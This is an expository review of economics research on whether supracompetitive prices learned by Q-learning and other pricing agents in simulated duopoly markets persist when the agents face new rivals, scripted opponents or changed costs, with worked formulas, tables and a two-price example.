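# Whether collusive policies learned by pricing agents survive new rivals and changed markets

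## What do pricing agents learn, and what would it mean for it to survive a change?

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set the price of a good, often many times a day and in response to what competitors charge. It is common in online retail. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to price roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon, and a report that by 2018 the average price there changed every ten minutes. Some pricing software follows fixed rules, while other software learns by trying prices and favouring those that earn well. When two learning programs compete in a simulated market, they often settle on prices well above the competitive level without being instructed to or exchanging messages.

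Economists call a price above the one-shot competitive level supracompetitive, whatever keeps it there. Collusion usually has a narrower meaning, high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Tacit collusion is collusion without an agreement, and most jurisdictions permit it. Researchers disagree about whether the high prices that pricing agents learn to charge count as collusion.

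Those prices may depend on the conditions in which the agents learned them. A program that keeps prices high against one rival in one market may fail to do so against another rival, or after costs rise. Bichler and colleagues report that margins rose 28% in German two-station petrol markets once both stations had adopted pricing software, which suggests that pricing agents can keep prices high outside simulations. But field data do not settle whether those prices would survive a change, because firms rarely let anyone inspect the software. The detailed evidence therefore comes from simulated markets, where a researcher can check what an agent would do in any situation.

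### The test market

Most of that evidence comes from one simulated market and its close variants. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made it the standard test bed. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, customers respond, and each firm collects its profit. Customers can also buy from neither firm, which the model treats as buying an "outside good". Demand has the logit form, so in period $t$ firm $i$ sells

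$$q_{i,t}=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_{i,t})/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_{1,t})/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_{2,t})/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the firm's price, $a_i$ is the quality of its product and $a_0$ is the attraction of the outside good. $\mu$ measures how different customers find the two products. When $\mu$ is close to zero, a tiny price gap moves almost all customers to the cheaper firm. Profit is $(p_{i,t}-c)\,q_{i,t}$, where $c$ is marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. The baseline market has $c=1$, $a_1=a_2=2$, $a_0=0$ and $\mu=0.25$.

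The two benchmarks are the Nash price, about 1.473, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single round, and the monopoly price, about 1.925, which maximizes the firms' joint profit. The agents choose from fifteen equally spaced prices between roughly 1.43 and 1.97, so they can price below the Nash price or above the monopoly price. Neither benchmark is exactly one of the fifteen prices, which slightly affects how to read the results.

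### Two ways to score the same outcome

A collusion index places an outcome on a scale from 0 at Nash to 1 at monopoly. It can run on prices or on profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in this market and found them charging 1.775 on average. On prices, the index is

$$\frac{1.775-1.473}{1.925-1.473}=\frac{0.302}{0.452}\approx 0.67$$

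Calculating the index on profits requires the demand formula. If both firms charge 1.775, each sells 0.416 units at a profit of 0.775 per unit, and so earns 0.322. Each would earn 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The index on profits is therefore about 0.87 for the same prices.

A third convention is to report the price as a percentage above Nash. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained neural-network agents in the same market and reports their mean price of 1.6461 both as 11.75% above Nash and as 38.3% of the way from Nash to monopoly. The table compares these cases, with sales and profits calculated from the demand formula for two firms charging the same price.

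| Price charged by both firms | Units sold by each | Profit of each | Index on prices | Index on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.646 (Banerjee's agents) | 0.446 | 0.288 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1.775 (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents) | 0.416 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

The profit and price indices differ because profit flattens out near its peak. Raising the price from the Nash level adds a lot of profit at first, but almost none near the monopoly price. So the 85% that Calvano and colleagues report on profits is roughly the same result as the 0.67 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report on prices. The choice of index also changes the size of measured effects. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) found that keeping one partner throughout training, instead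 of switching among several, raised the agents' profit index by 0.27 and their price index by 0.17.

Small positive values on the profit index are also weak evidence of collusion. In Arslan and colleagues' version of the market, firms that price at random score 0.38. Calvano and colleagues point out that two firms charging the nearest grid price above Nash score about 0.12 purely from rounding, and about −0.02 if they charge the nearest one below. A profit index of 0.1 after a change in the market is, for practical purposes, competitive pricing.

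### How a Q-learning agent works

The agents in most of these studies use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that relies on a table with a row for each situation, or state, the agent can be in and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that state and choosing well afterwards. In the standard set-up, the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With fifteen possible prices per firm, there are 225 states and 3,375 cells. The agent starts with no model of demand and no information about its rival beyond the rival's last price.

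After each period the agent corrects one cell:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi_t+\delta\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the price the agent charged, and $\pi_t$ is the profit it earned. The next state is $s'$, and the "max" term is the highest entry in that state's row. The discount factor $\delta$, here 0.95, sets how much future profit counts relative to present profit. The learning rate $\alpha$, 0.15 in the case Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate.

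Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the agent earns 0.322, and the best entry in the next state's row is 6.44. The bracket comes to 0.322 + 0.95 × 6.44, or 6.44, and the cell moves from 6.00 to 6.07. (The figure of 6.44 is what 0.322 a period is worth for ever at this discount factor.)

An agent that always charged the price with the highest entry would never learn about the others, so it also explores. In period $t$, it picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$ and otherwise charges the price with the highest entry. When $\beta$ is 0.000004, all choices are random at the start, about 67% after 100,000 periods, and under 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues stop training once each agent's preferred price in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Each agent then has a policy, a rule that gives a price for each state. Switching off both learning and exploration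 makes this a frozen policy, which always sets the same price in response to the same two prices from last period.

The method is slow because the agents can learn to collude only once both have mostly stopped experimenting. Frick (2026) calculates in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that twenty visits to every cell would take only 67,500 periods of steady random exploration. But a rival that prices at random neither rewards restraint nor punishes a price cut, so the best reply to it cannot be collusive. Waiting for experimentation to decline raises the total to around a million periods.

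### The baseline result and the forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 training sessions for each setting of the learning parameters. The average profit index was between 70% and 90% across all settings, and 85% in the case they studied most closely. In that case, both agents settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, they settled on constant but different prices, and in the rest they cycled through two or more prices.

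Agents might charge high prices only because they failed to learn. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers took trained pairs and forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most that period. Then they let both policies run. The forced cut put the pair off-path, meaning in a combination of past prices that does not occur in its settled play. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and then both prices climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. For example, the rival dropped from a settled price of 1.78 to about 1.54, more or less regardless of the size of the forced cut. In over 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the agent that made it.

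Calvano and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment, and they have supporting evidence. Agents without memory, which cannot react to a price cut, price close to the competitive level. So do agents that care little about the future; at $\delta = 0.35$, the profit index falls to 16%. When the forced cut is small, both agents then price below the forced price before their prices recover, which they argue is hard to reconcile with a system that simply returns to its resting point.

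Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that forced price rises set off price wars, as forced cuts do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed both results in a study of 1,024 pairs. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. After a forced rise to the monopoly price, which a colluding partner should welcome, the rival still dropped its price to around 1.51 in 960 pairs. Repeated-game theory allows a scheme that answers any departure with low prices, so these results don't rule out punishment, but the drop and recovery alone can't establish it. Arslan and colleagues add that a firm simply playing its best one-period reply will also cut its price when undercut. In their experiment, this accounted for a third to a half of what the test would count as punishment when the rival could see the cut.

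Banerjee's neural-network agents come closer to textbook behavior, lowering their prices after a rival's cut and raising them after a rival's rise. However, each of their six available moves is defined relative to the rival's current price (match it, undercut it by one step, and so on), and an agent that always matched would produce the same pattern. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a learned punishment rule than it first appears.

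This dispute matters for whether collusive policies would survive a new rival. An agent that had learned a general rule, such as "keep prices high and answer any undercutting", could apply it to the new rival. But if the agent's table just happens to lead back to one particular pair of prices when combined with one particular partner's table, the agent might have learned nothing it could use against anyone else.

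### Two senses of "robust"

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, the finding is robust: it holds when firms differ in their costs or demand, when the number of firms changes and when the market is uncertain in several ways. The results support this well. The profit index is 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and it is still 71% when one firm's marginal cost is a quarter of the other's. The most damaging of these checks has a firm enter and leave the market at random. The index then falls below 60%, and deviations become profitable in a good share of cases.

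In all of these checks, though, Calvano and colleagues built the altered market first and then trained new agents in it from scratch. The checks show that the learning process tends to produce high prices in many different markets, but not that a policy learned in one market keeps working in another. The same limit applies even to the runs with random demand or random entry, because the agents face those shocks throughout training and can fit their tables to them.

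The other sense of "robust" is whether a pair of agents that has already been trained keeps its prices high when something changes. Neither kind of robustness implies the other. A learning method could reach high prices in every market where it was tried, while each policy it produced was useless outside its own training run. The 2020 paper includes one experiment of this second type. It swapped the partners of trained agents, and the profit index at first fell from 85% to about 20%.

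People who call algorithmic collusion robust or fragile often confuse whether agents learn to collude under given conditions with whether agents that have already learned to collude keep doing so when conditions change. One researcher may find that collusion survives cost differences and another that it collapses, and both may be right, because the first trained the agents on those costs and the second did not.

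### Training contexts and testing contexts

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, gave the second sense a formal shape. They describe each market as a game with a fixed "context" $k$, which the agents cannot observe. In their experiments the context consists of two things, the random seed that starts the learning process and the firms' marginal costs. A policy carries the label of the context in which the agent learned it, so $b_1^{k'}$ is firm 1's policy from context $k'$. Its performance depends on that policy, on the rival's policy and on the market where they meet. In training all three share a context:

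$$\mathcal{M}_1\big(b_1^{k'},\,b_2^{k'},\,G_{k'}\big)$$

In testing, the rival comes from another training run and the two meet in a third context:

$$\mathcal{M}_1\big(b_1^{k'},\,b_2^{k''},\,G_{k'''}\big)$$

The measure $\mathcal{M}$ is a collusion index based on profits. The third context is included because the two training runs may have ended at different prices, so the new pair needs a starting point, which Eschenbaum and colleagues draw at random.

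Changing only the seed is enough to give an agent a new rival. Two runs with different seeds explore differently by chance and end with different tables, even when they settle on the same price. Pairing agents from separate runs is called rematching, and it isolates the effect of the partner because costs, demand and the price grid stay the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use terms from laboratory economics, calling the usual test of agents that trained together the "partner" treatment and rematching the "stranger" treatment.

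A change in the market itself is harder to test cleanly. A frozen table policy responds only to last period's prices. If costs rise and the same two frozen agents carry on, they will charge exactly what they charged before while the Nash and monopoly prices change, so the survival of their price would mean very little. Eschenbaum and colleagues avoid this problem by introducing the cost change through the rival. Each agent keeps the cost it trained with and meets an opponent that trained with a different one, from a range of 1 to 1.7. They also raise product quality in step with cost, so that the Nash and joint-maximum profits stay the same in every market and only the corresponding prices change. This makes the test fairly easy, because an agent could in principle cope by shifting its expectations along the price grid. The drawback is that a new cost always arrives with a new rival. Adding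 a seller is harder still, since a table with rows for two past prices has no row for three.

The remaining change is to let the agent resume learning. This can be combined with either of the others, and it changes what a good result means. If prices fall after a rematch and then rise again while the agents update their tables, the old policy did not survive. The agents learned to set high prices again, perhaps helped by what was already in their tables. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore test the frozen policies first and allow updating only afterwards.

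A fair objection to testing pricing agents with their learning frozen is that a real firm would probably let its software keep learning. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) designs its test around this objection. It defines a firm's strategy as a trained policy plus a rule for updating it, and scores the two together over a limited number of rounds, counting the profit from every round.

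Frozen policies are still worth studying because learning in the market takes so long. The agents that Eschenbaum and colleagues trained needed over two million rounds on average. At Amazon's reported pace of one price change every ten minutes, even one million rounds would take 19 years, and the firm would set its prices more or less at random in the early part of that period. Faster algorithms shorten the wait, but it is still long. A firm that wants a learning agent will therefore train it in simulation before using it in the market, and for a long while the agent's behavior there will mostly reflect what it learned in simulation.

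Whether that is a problem depends on how well strategies learned in self-training work against other opponents. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on handing pricing to software, trains its Q-learning agents against copies of themselves in simulation, on the grounds that this yields strategies that generalise well across a variety of opponents. Calvano and colleagues are more doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo could train against itself and then beat human professionals because Go is a zero-sum game, in which nearly everything learned in practice still applies against a new opponent. High prices, by contrast, require two firms to coordinate, and different pairs can learn to coordinate in different ways.

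## What happens when a trained agent meets a rival it never trained with?

The high prices mostly disappear. Three research teams have paired frozen Q-learning policies with new rivals in an otherwise unchanged market, and each found that most of the new pairings could not sustain the prices the agents had charged with their original partners. What replaces those prices is less clear, because average prices can look like ordinary competition even when the agents are behaving quite differently.

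### Rematching with learning off

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained 250 pairs of pricing agents at each of eight cost levels, with twenty prices to choose from. With their training partners, the agents reached average profit indices of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the cost level. The researchers then rematched agents whose training had differed only in the random seed. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the rematched agents earned about the Nash profit on average.

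The high profits did not return even when the pairs played on until their prices settled. With both tables frozen, the previous round's prices fully determine the next round's. Each agent has twenty possible prices, so there are only 400 combinations, and within 400 rounds the pair must return to one it has already visited. From then on it repeats the same loop, so more rounds would not change the outcome.

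Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the test on a larger scale, with 2,000 random matches among agents from their 1,024 trained pairs. They averaged each match's long-run price over all 225 combinations of past prices, so that the starting prices would not affect the result. The price index fell from 0.669 with training partners to 0.134 with new rivals, or from about 1.775 to 1.53 in price terms. The Nash price is 1.473.

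This happens because agents from different training runs respond differently to combinations of past prices other than the ones they settled on. They have often settled on different prices as well, but that mismatch doesn't explain the result. In matches between agents whose pairs had settled on the same price, the index was 0.138, practically the same as in other matches.

Suppose two agents from different runs each settled on a constant price of 1.78 with their original partners. Each agent then charges 1.78 whenever both of last period's prices were 1.78. If the new pair starts at that price, it will stay there forever, so the collapse in these same-price matches comes entirely from other starting points. Eschenbaum and colleagues mapped two such mixed pairs and report several possible endings for each, none of them the old price, presumably because no other starting point led back to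 it.

So in a market where prices were already high, a firm could bring in an unfamiliar agent that had settled on the same price and see no change until something disturbed prices. This exception is narrow because two separate runs would have to settle on the same price, and most pairs in the baseline experiment by Calvano and colleagues never settled on one common price at all.

### What "Nash on average" hides

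Strangers don't compete normally, even though their average price is near the Nash level. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso plotted how often stranger pairs charged each price, the outcomes split between the lowest price on the grid, 1.43, which is below the Nash price, and a diffuse band of prices above it. The average falls between the two groups, so it doesn't represent the prices in either one.

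The average price was below Nash in only 7.4% of the matches, even though so much of the play happens at the floor. Each match counts once, by its average over all starting points, so a match that spends much of its time at the floor can still average above Nash if its other prices are well above the floor.

The average price can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one firm always charges 1.43, while its rival charges 1.43 in half the rounds and 1.85 in the other half, so neither ever charges the Nash price. The average price is 1.535, which is an index of 0.14, about what the rematches produced. By the demand formula, however, the firms earn an average of 0.216 each per round, less than the 0.223 each would earn if both charged the Nash price. The firm that stays at 1.43 earns 0.269 and its rival earns 0.164.

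Luo and colleagues found low profits of this kind in a third rematching experiment. They took twelve pairs of trained Q-learning policies, with fifteen prices per firm, and totaled the profits of random pairings over the first 100 rounds. Most pairings earned less than they would have with both firms charging the competitive price. The test was small and short, and it partly measures how the agents behave before their prices settle. Those early rounds would still matter to a firm that had just started using the software.

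Customers benefit from the collapse, since average prices fall a lot. But the agents have not switched to a sensible competitive strategy. An agent that had learned to compete whenever coordination failed would charge close to 1.473 and protect its profit.

The standard test for punishment, which forces one agent to cut its price, also stops working when the agents did not train together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran it on such pairs and could not distinguish any effect from ordinary fluctuations. Before the cut, these pairs had no stable high price to defend.

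### Scripted rivals

In a rematch, both agents face an unfamiliar situation, so either could be the cause if collusion breaks down. A scripted rival removes that ambiguity because it follows a simple rule written by the researcher. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested each of their 2,048 trained agents against nine such rivals. The price index, here for the trained agent's own price, averaged 0.155 with a standard deviation of 0.173, compared with an average of 0.67 when the same agents played their training partners.

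High prices would be a mistake against some of these rivals, so a low average price is not in itself a failure. One rival charged the Nash price in every round, and the best reply is to charge the same. Against it, the trained agents averaged an index of 0.12, or a price of about 1.53, which is if anything a little too high.

The rival that charged the monopoly price in every round is more informative. It never undercuts or retaliates, so an agent with a general habit of keeping prices high should have no trouble doing so here. An agent that was good at exploiting a passive rival would undercut it by charging about 1.66, the most profitable price under the demand formula. The trained agents averaged an index of 0.22, or a price of about 1.57, which is lower than either kind of agent would charge.

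These two rivals produced the lowest and highest averages of the nine, but the averages differ by only about 0.045, barely more than one step on the price grid. So a rival that always charged the monopoly price got almost the same treatment, on average, as one that always charged the competitive price.

### A rival that punishes for ever

Another scripted rival uses a rule that game theorists call grim trigger. It charges a high, cooperative price until the other firm undercuts it, then switches permanently to the Nash price. This is the textbook way to sustain collusion, and a trained agent that responds to threats ought to do well against it.

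The result depends on the past prices set at the start of the test. If they are chosen at random, one will usually be low, and the grim-trigger rule treats that as a price cut. The punishment then begins in the first round, before the trained agent has done anything. From that point the grim-trigger rival behaves exactly like one that always charges the Nash price, so the test can't show whether the agent would treat the two differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore set both past prices to the cooperative level, so that the agent had a high price to maintain.

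Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut the rival within four periods. This triggered the rival's permanent punishment, and these agents never went back to cooperating. If the cooperative price is 1.775, for example, the best possible cut raises the agent's profit from 0.322 to 0.353 for one period. After that, the agent can earn at most 0.223 per period, because the rival will never again charge more than the Nash price.

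Some of the agents may have triggered the punishment simply by following their usual pricing. About 40% of the trained pairs had settled on a repeating cycle of prices, and an agent following its half of a cycle will eventually cut its price. Others may have settled on a constant price different from the one used in the test, so the test would have started them off-path. The 77% figure is therefore poor evidence that the agents seek short-term gains, and much better evidence that most of them have no general rule for sustaining cooperation with a partner that is ready to enforce it.

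The agents' tables could have held such a rule. The researchers wrote two punishing policies by hand in the same format. One punished a price cut for as long as it lasted and then forgave it. The other punished for ever, using its own last price to track whether punishment had begun. Both worked as intended against a rival that cut its price for five periods.

The training schedule could also explain this behavior, because these agents trained for a fixed two million steps, with the market reset to random prices every 10,000. To check, the researchers trained five more pairs without resets, using Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule. Four of the five agents they tested undercut the grim-trigger rival, and the fifth never did. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the resets caused the behavior.

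### When one seller does not collude

In a rematch, each agent has learned to charge high prices with a previous rival. A market might instead contain a seller that never learned to collude, such as a shopkeeper who sets prices by hand. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied this case mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, without training any agents.

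Their market is harsher than the simulated one. $N$ sellers with zero costs sell identical goods, and in each round the seller with the lowest price takes every customer. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the competitive price is close to 0. The pricing programs start in an approximate equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain more than a tiny amount by switching to another strategy. One seller then switches while the others keep their strategies, which, like frozen policies, can react to past prices but are never revised.

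The seller that switches adopts a no-regret strategy. Over a long period, it earns almost as much as the best single fixed price would have earned, given what its rivals charged. Many simple trial-and-error methods meet this standard, and the researchers use no-regret strategies as a rough model of a person setting prices.

If the seller that switches was earning no more than the median profit, then the average market price falls to the order of

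$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}$$

Ignoring a constant factor, this is about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. The sellers together can earn at most 1 per round, so a seller in the lower half of the ranking can earn only about $2/N$, because at least half of the sellers earn as much or more. The market was in equilibrium, so switching strategy cannot have made that seller noticeably better off, and it still earns about $2/N$ or less. But if its rivals had kept their prices high for much of the time, some fixed price just below theirs would have earned far more than that, and a no-regret seller would have earned nearly as much as that fixed price. The rivals therefore can't have kept their prices high for much of the time.

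The condition about median profit is necessary. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price stays near 1 after the most profitable seller switches, however many sellers there are. When several sellers switch, the condition isn't needed, and the remaining programs don't have to start in equilibrium. With $M$ sellers using no-regret strategies, the price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$, which is 0.74 for two of these sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

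All of this assumes that the other programs don't adapt. If they know which seller has switched and what it is now doing, and can work out new strategies in response, there is again an equilibrium with a price near 1 for any number of sellers.

This theorem can't explain why two Q-learning agents fail to collude when rematched, although in both cases an unfamiliar seller breaks up collusion. The theorem's collapse comes from many sellers sharing a limited profit, and the rematching experiments used only two sellers. For $N=2$ the formula gives 0.85, and the researchers describe strategies that keep the price that high after one of the two sellers switches. These strategies punish with a carefully chosen mixture of prices instead of the lowest possible one.

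The equilibrium assumption doesn't fit the Q-learning agents well either. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, at least one agent could have earned more by playing differently against the agent it trained with. The single-seller theorem also holds under the weaker condition that each seller prefers its program to a no-regret strategy, but these experiments did not test whether Q-learning agents meet that condition.

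### Other algorithms and other markets

All three frozen rematches used table-based Q-learning, two sellers and the same form of demand, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims accordingly. The experiments used different price grids and costs, so the collapse doesn't depend on one parameter setting, but it could still be specific to Q-learning. A table-based agent learns about each combination of past prices separately. Neural networks, such as the agents Frick trained, learn a smooth function of past prices, so experience at one price also changes their behavior at nearby ones. In 36% of the forced cuts he tested, their learned responses made undercutting unprofitable. That could plausibly help them against rivals they never trained with, though it doesn't show that they would cope.

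Few studies directly test other learning algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, compares several types of agent but has each type compete only with itself, and leaves mixtures of types to later work.

Luo and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning and with an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which favors prices that have earned well and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. For each trained policy, they computed the rival that would earn the most against it. UCB policies colluded with their training partners, but the computed rival could often exploit them. Q-learning did better, as some of its policies kept colluding even with this rival. A frozen Q-learning policy can therefore support high prices with a rival it never trained with. However, each rival in this test was computed to fit the policy it faced,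 unlike an agent from another training run, which would have learned its own way of pricing.

Trained Q-learning agents were no better at keeping prices high with an unfamiliar language-model agent than with an unfamiliar Q-learner. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired frozen Q-learning agents with a language-model agent in ten runs of 1,000 periods. Prices stayed only about 2% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two language-model agents.

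The clearest exception to the pattern comes from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. Some of the agents trained against a scripted rival that copied the agent's last price. Undercutting such a rival is pointless after the first round, and the agents learned to charge roughly the monopoly price. Tran and Yu then paired one of these agents with a copy of itself, which it had not trained against. Prices stayed high, with a profit index of 0.96.

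These agents succeeded because they had learned to ignore their rival. When Tran and Yu forced one copy to cut its price by 10%, the other did not react, and a seller could have profited by undercutting it. Agents trained against a rival that cheated learned to match price cuts in full. Paired with copies of themselves, they earned the same high profits, and in four of nine training runs their matching made a 10% cut unprofitable. High prices can therefore outlast a change of rival when an agent has learned a simple enough rule, but an agent that has only learned to charge a high price is vulnerable to a rival that undercuts it.

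## Why do high prices fail to carry over to a new rival?

After any disturbance, both agents' tables together determine where prices go next. In training, each agent learns responses that bring back a high price when combined with its partner's particular responses. A new rival responds differently, so the same responses usually fail to restore the high price. A market with only two prices is enough to show this, and is small enough to check by hand.

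### A two-price example

Suppose two firms each use a pricing agent that can charge a high price, H, or a low price, L, and that sees both firms' prices from the last round. If both charge H, each earns 3. If both charge L, each earns 1. If only one charges L, it earns 4 and the other earns 0.

Pair A consists of two matchers. A matcher charges H if the two firms charged the same price last round, and L if they didn't. Pair B consists of a copier, which charges whatever its rival charged last round, and an agent that always charges H. The table gives the next prices after every possible round, with the copier's price first in pair B.

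| Last round | Pair A: matcher, matcher | Pair B: always-H, copier | Mixed pair: matcher, copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | H, H | H, H | H, H |
| H, L | L, L | H, H | L, H |
| L, H | L, L | H, L | L, L |
| L, L | H, H | H, L | H, L |

Pair A reaches H, H within two rounds from any starting prices. After a mismatch both agents charge L, and because those prices match, both then charge H. Pair B also needs at most two rounds, since its first agent charges H at once and the copier charges H in the next round. The two pairs can't be told apart from their settled prices alone.

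When a matcher from pair A plays a copier from pair B, both keep charging H if both charged H in the last round. From every other start, they keep repeating the same three rounds: H, L, then L, H, then L, L. Each agent earns 0, 4 and 1 in some order, an average of 5/3 per round instead of 3. Neither agent has changed its policy. After both charge L, the matcher returns to H, but the copier copies the matcher's previous L. Their prices then differ, so the matcher goes back to L.

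A matcher paired with the always-H agent has a different problem. If their first prices match, both keep charging H. If not, the matcher charges L in every later round because the prices never match, and it earns 4 a round while its rival earns nothing.

Two matchers from separate training runs would keep prices high together, so a new rival lowers prices only if it follows a different rule. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives an idea of how often that would happen. It reports 1,000 training runs of Q-learning agents in a version of the test market with two prices, Nash and monopoly, where an agent has only sixteen possible policies. In 41% of the runs, both agents became matchers, following a policy that game theorists call win-stay-lose-shift. About 53% of the runs ended in pairs of policies that were not best replies to each other.

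Among agents sampled one per run, 43% were matchers, so two agents from separate runs would both be matchers only about 18% of the time. The odds are far worse with fifteen prices, because the number of possible policies has 265 digits.

### Basins of attraction in the test market

The standard test market has 225 situations instead of four, but frozen policies still end in a loop, which may be a single pair of prices that repeats. A loop's basin of attraction is the set of starting situations that lead to it. Pairs A and B each have one basin that covers all four situations. The mixed pair of matcher and copier has two basins, one containing only H, H and the other containing the other three situations.

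Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced where prices went from every situation for each of their 1,024 trained pairs. In 914 pairs (89%), all 225 situations belonged to a single basin, meaning they led to the same long-run prices. Such a pair returns to its old prices after any disturbance, which explains why forced price rises and cuts ended in the same recovery.

With only 225 possible situations, prices might often return to their old level even without training. To test this, the researchers filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced price changes. Prices returned to their old level in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. The random pairs also took longer, averaging 14.08 rounds compared with 5.14 for trained pairs.

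The random pairs had 3.39 separate loops on average, and the largest basin covered 77.5% of the situations. This is about what chance would produce, since a map that sends each of 225 situations to a random successor has about 3.3 loops on average. Much of the tendency to return therefore comes from the map's small size. Training makes the return nearly certain and much faster, and it also leads to loops with higher prices. Among trained pairs, 94.2% of returns ended at a price index above 0.3, compared with 68.2% among random pairs.

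An agent's basin doesn't carry over to a new partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues mapped two mixed pairs, and neither could return to the old price. Each pair combined an agent from a pair that had recovered from every start with an agent from a pair that had several possible endings even before the swap. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, likewise found that the map of situations tends to break into separate basins when rematched agents fall back to competitive prices.

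### What the tables hold for unfamiliar situations

The tables differ so much off-path because exploration fades during training. Every combination of prices comes up at first, but later the agents encounter little besides their settled prices and the few situations that lead back to them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this a visitation funnel, and they describe the off-path entries as essentially untrained because they keep their starting values or reflect only a handful of visits.

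"Untrained" is a little too strong for the original 2020 settings, where random exploration alone gives each cell about twenty updates. At a learning rate of 0.15, that leaves only about 4% of the starting value. But most off-path combinations come up only while both agents are exploring heavily, so the agent learns which prices are profitable against a rival that prices more or less at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.58, whatever last round's prices were. By the end of training the rival no longer prices at random, but the agent has had little chance to correct what it learned.

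This would also help explain why rematched agents charge such low prices. Two tables of random numbers would produce an average price of about 1.70, halfway between Nash and monopoly, but the rematched agents averaged about 1.53, so their off-path entries can't be purely random. Those entries tend to favor low prices, and the rematched agents have no shared way to return to high ones.

Agents also differ widely in how they respond to the same move by a rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked up each agent's response to every rival price in its table, given that the agent had just charged its settled price, and compared these responses with the best one-period replies. The rank correlation between the two would be 1 if the agent's price rose whenever the best reply did. It averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. Some agents mostly responded to higher rival prices by charging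 less.

If limited experience is the cause, adding prices without adding training should weaken coordination, because the same number of rounds has to cover more cells. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by training 1,024 pairs for two million rounds on each of several price grids that covered the same range.

| Prices available to each firm | Cells in each table | Collusion index on prices |
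|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

With 200 prices, there are four times as many cells as training rounds, so at least three quarters of the cells are never updated.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that prices stay above Nash even on the finest grid. The simplest explanation is that these agents never learned to coordinate and still price as if their rival were choosing at random. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best price against such a rival. The pairs trained on the two finest grids also barely differed from one another, with a standard deviation below 0.003.

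In the original 2020 experiments, agents with a hundred prices trained longer, until their policies stopped changing, and still reached a profit index of 70%. Finer grids therefore seem to make coordination slower to learn but not impossible. The grid experiment tested agents only with their training partners, so it supports this account of how the tables form but provides no direct evidence about new rivals.

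### Could an agent do better against its own partner?

If an agent's off-path entries are poor, even its training partner should be able to exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held each agent's partner's policy fixed and computed the most profitable policy against it, taking all of the partner's reactions into account. The gain from switching to that policy averaged 17.5% of long-run profit, with a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response. In the five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%.

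That seems to contradict the forced-cut test. In 92% of the same pairs, a one-period price cut lost money for the agent that made it. The cut brought in an extra 0.035 on average, but the low prices that followed cost 0.208.

Both results can hold because the forced-cut test allows only one kind of deviation. The agent deviates for a single round and then returns to its old policy, which also sets low prices in the rounds that follow. The best-response calculation lets the agent choose a new price in every situation and keep deviating for as long as that is profitable.

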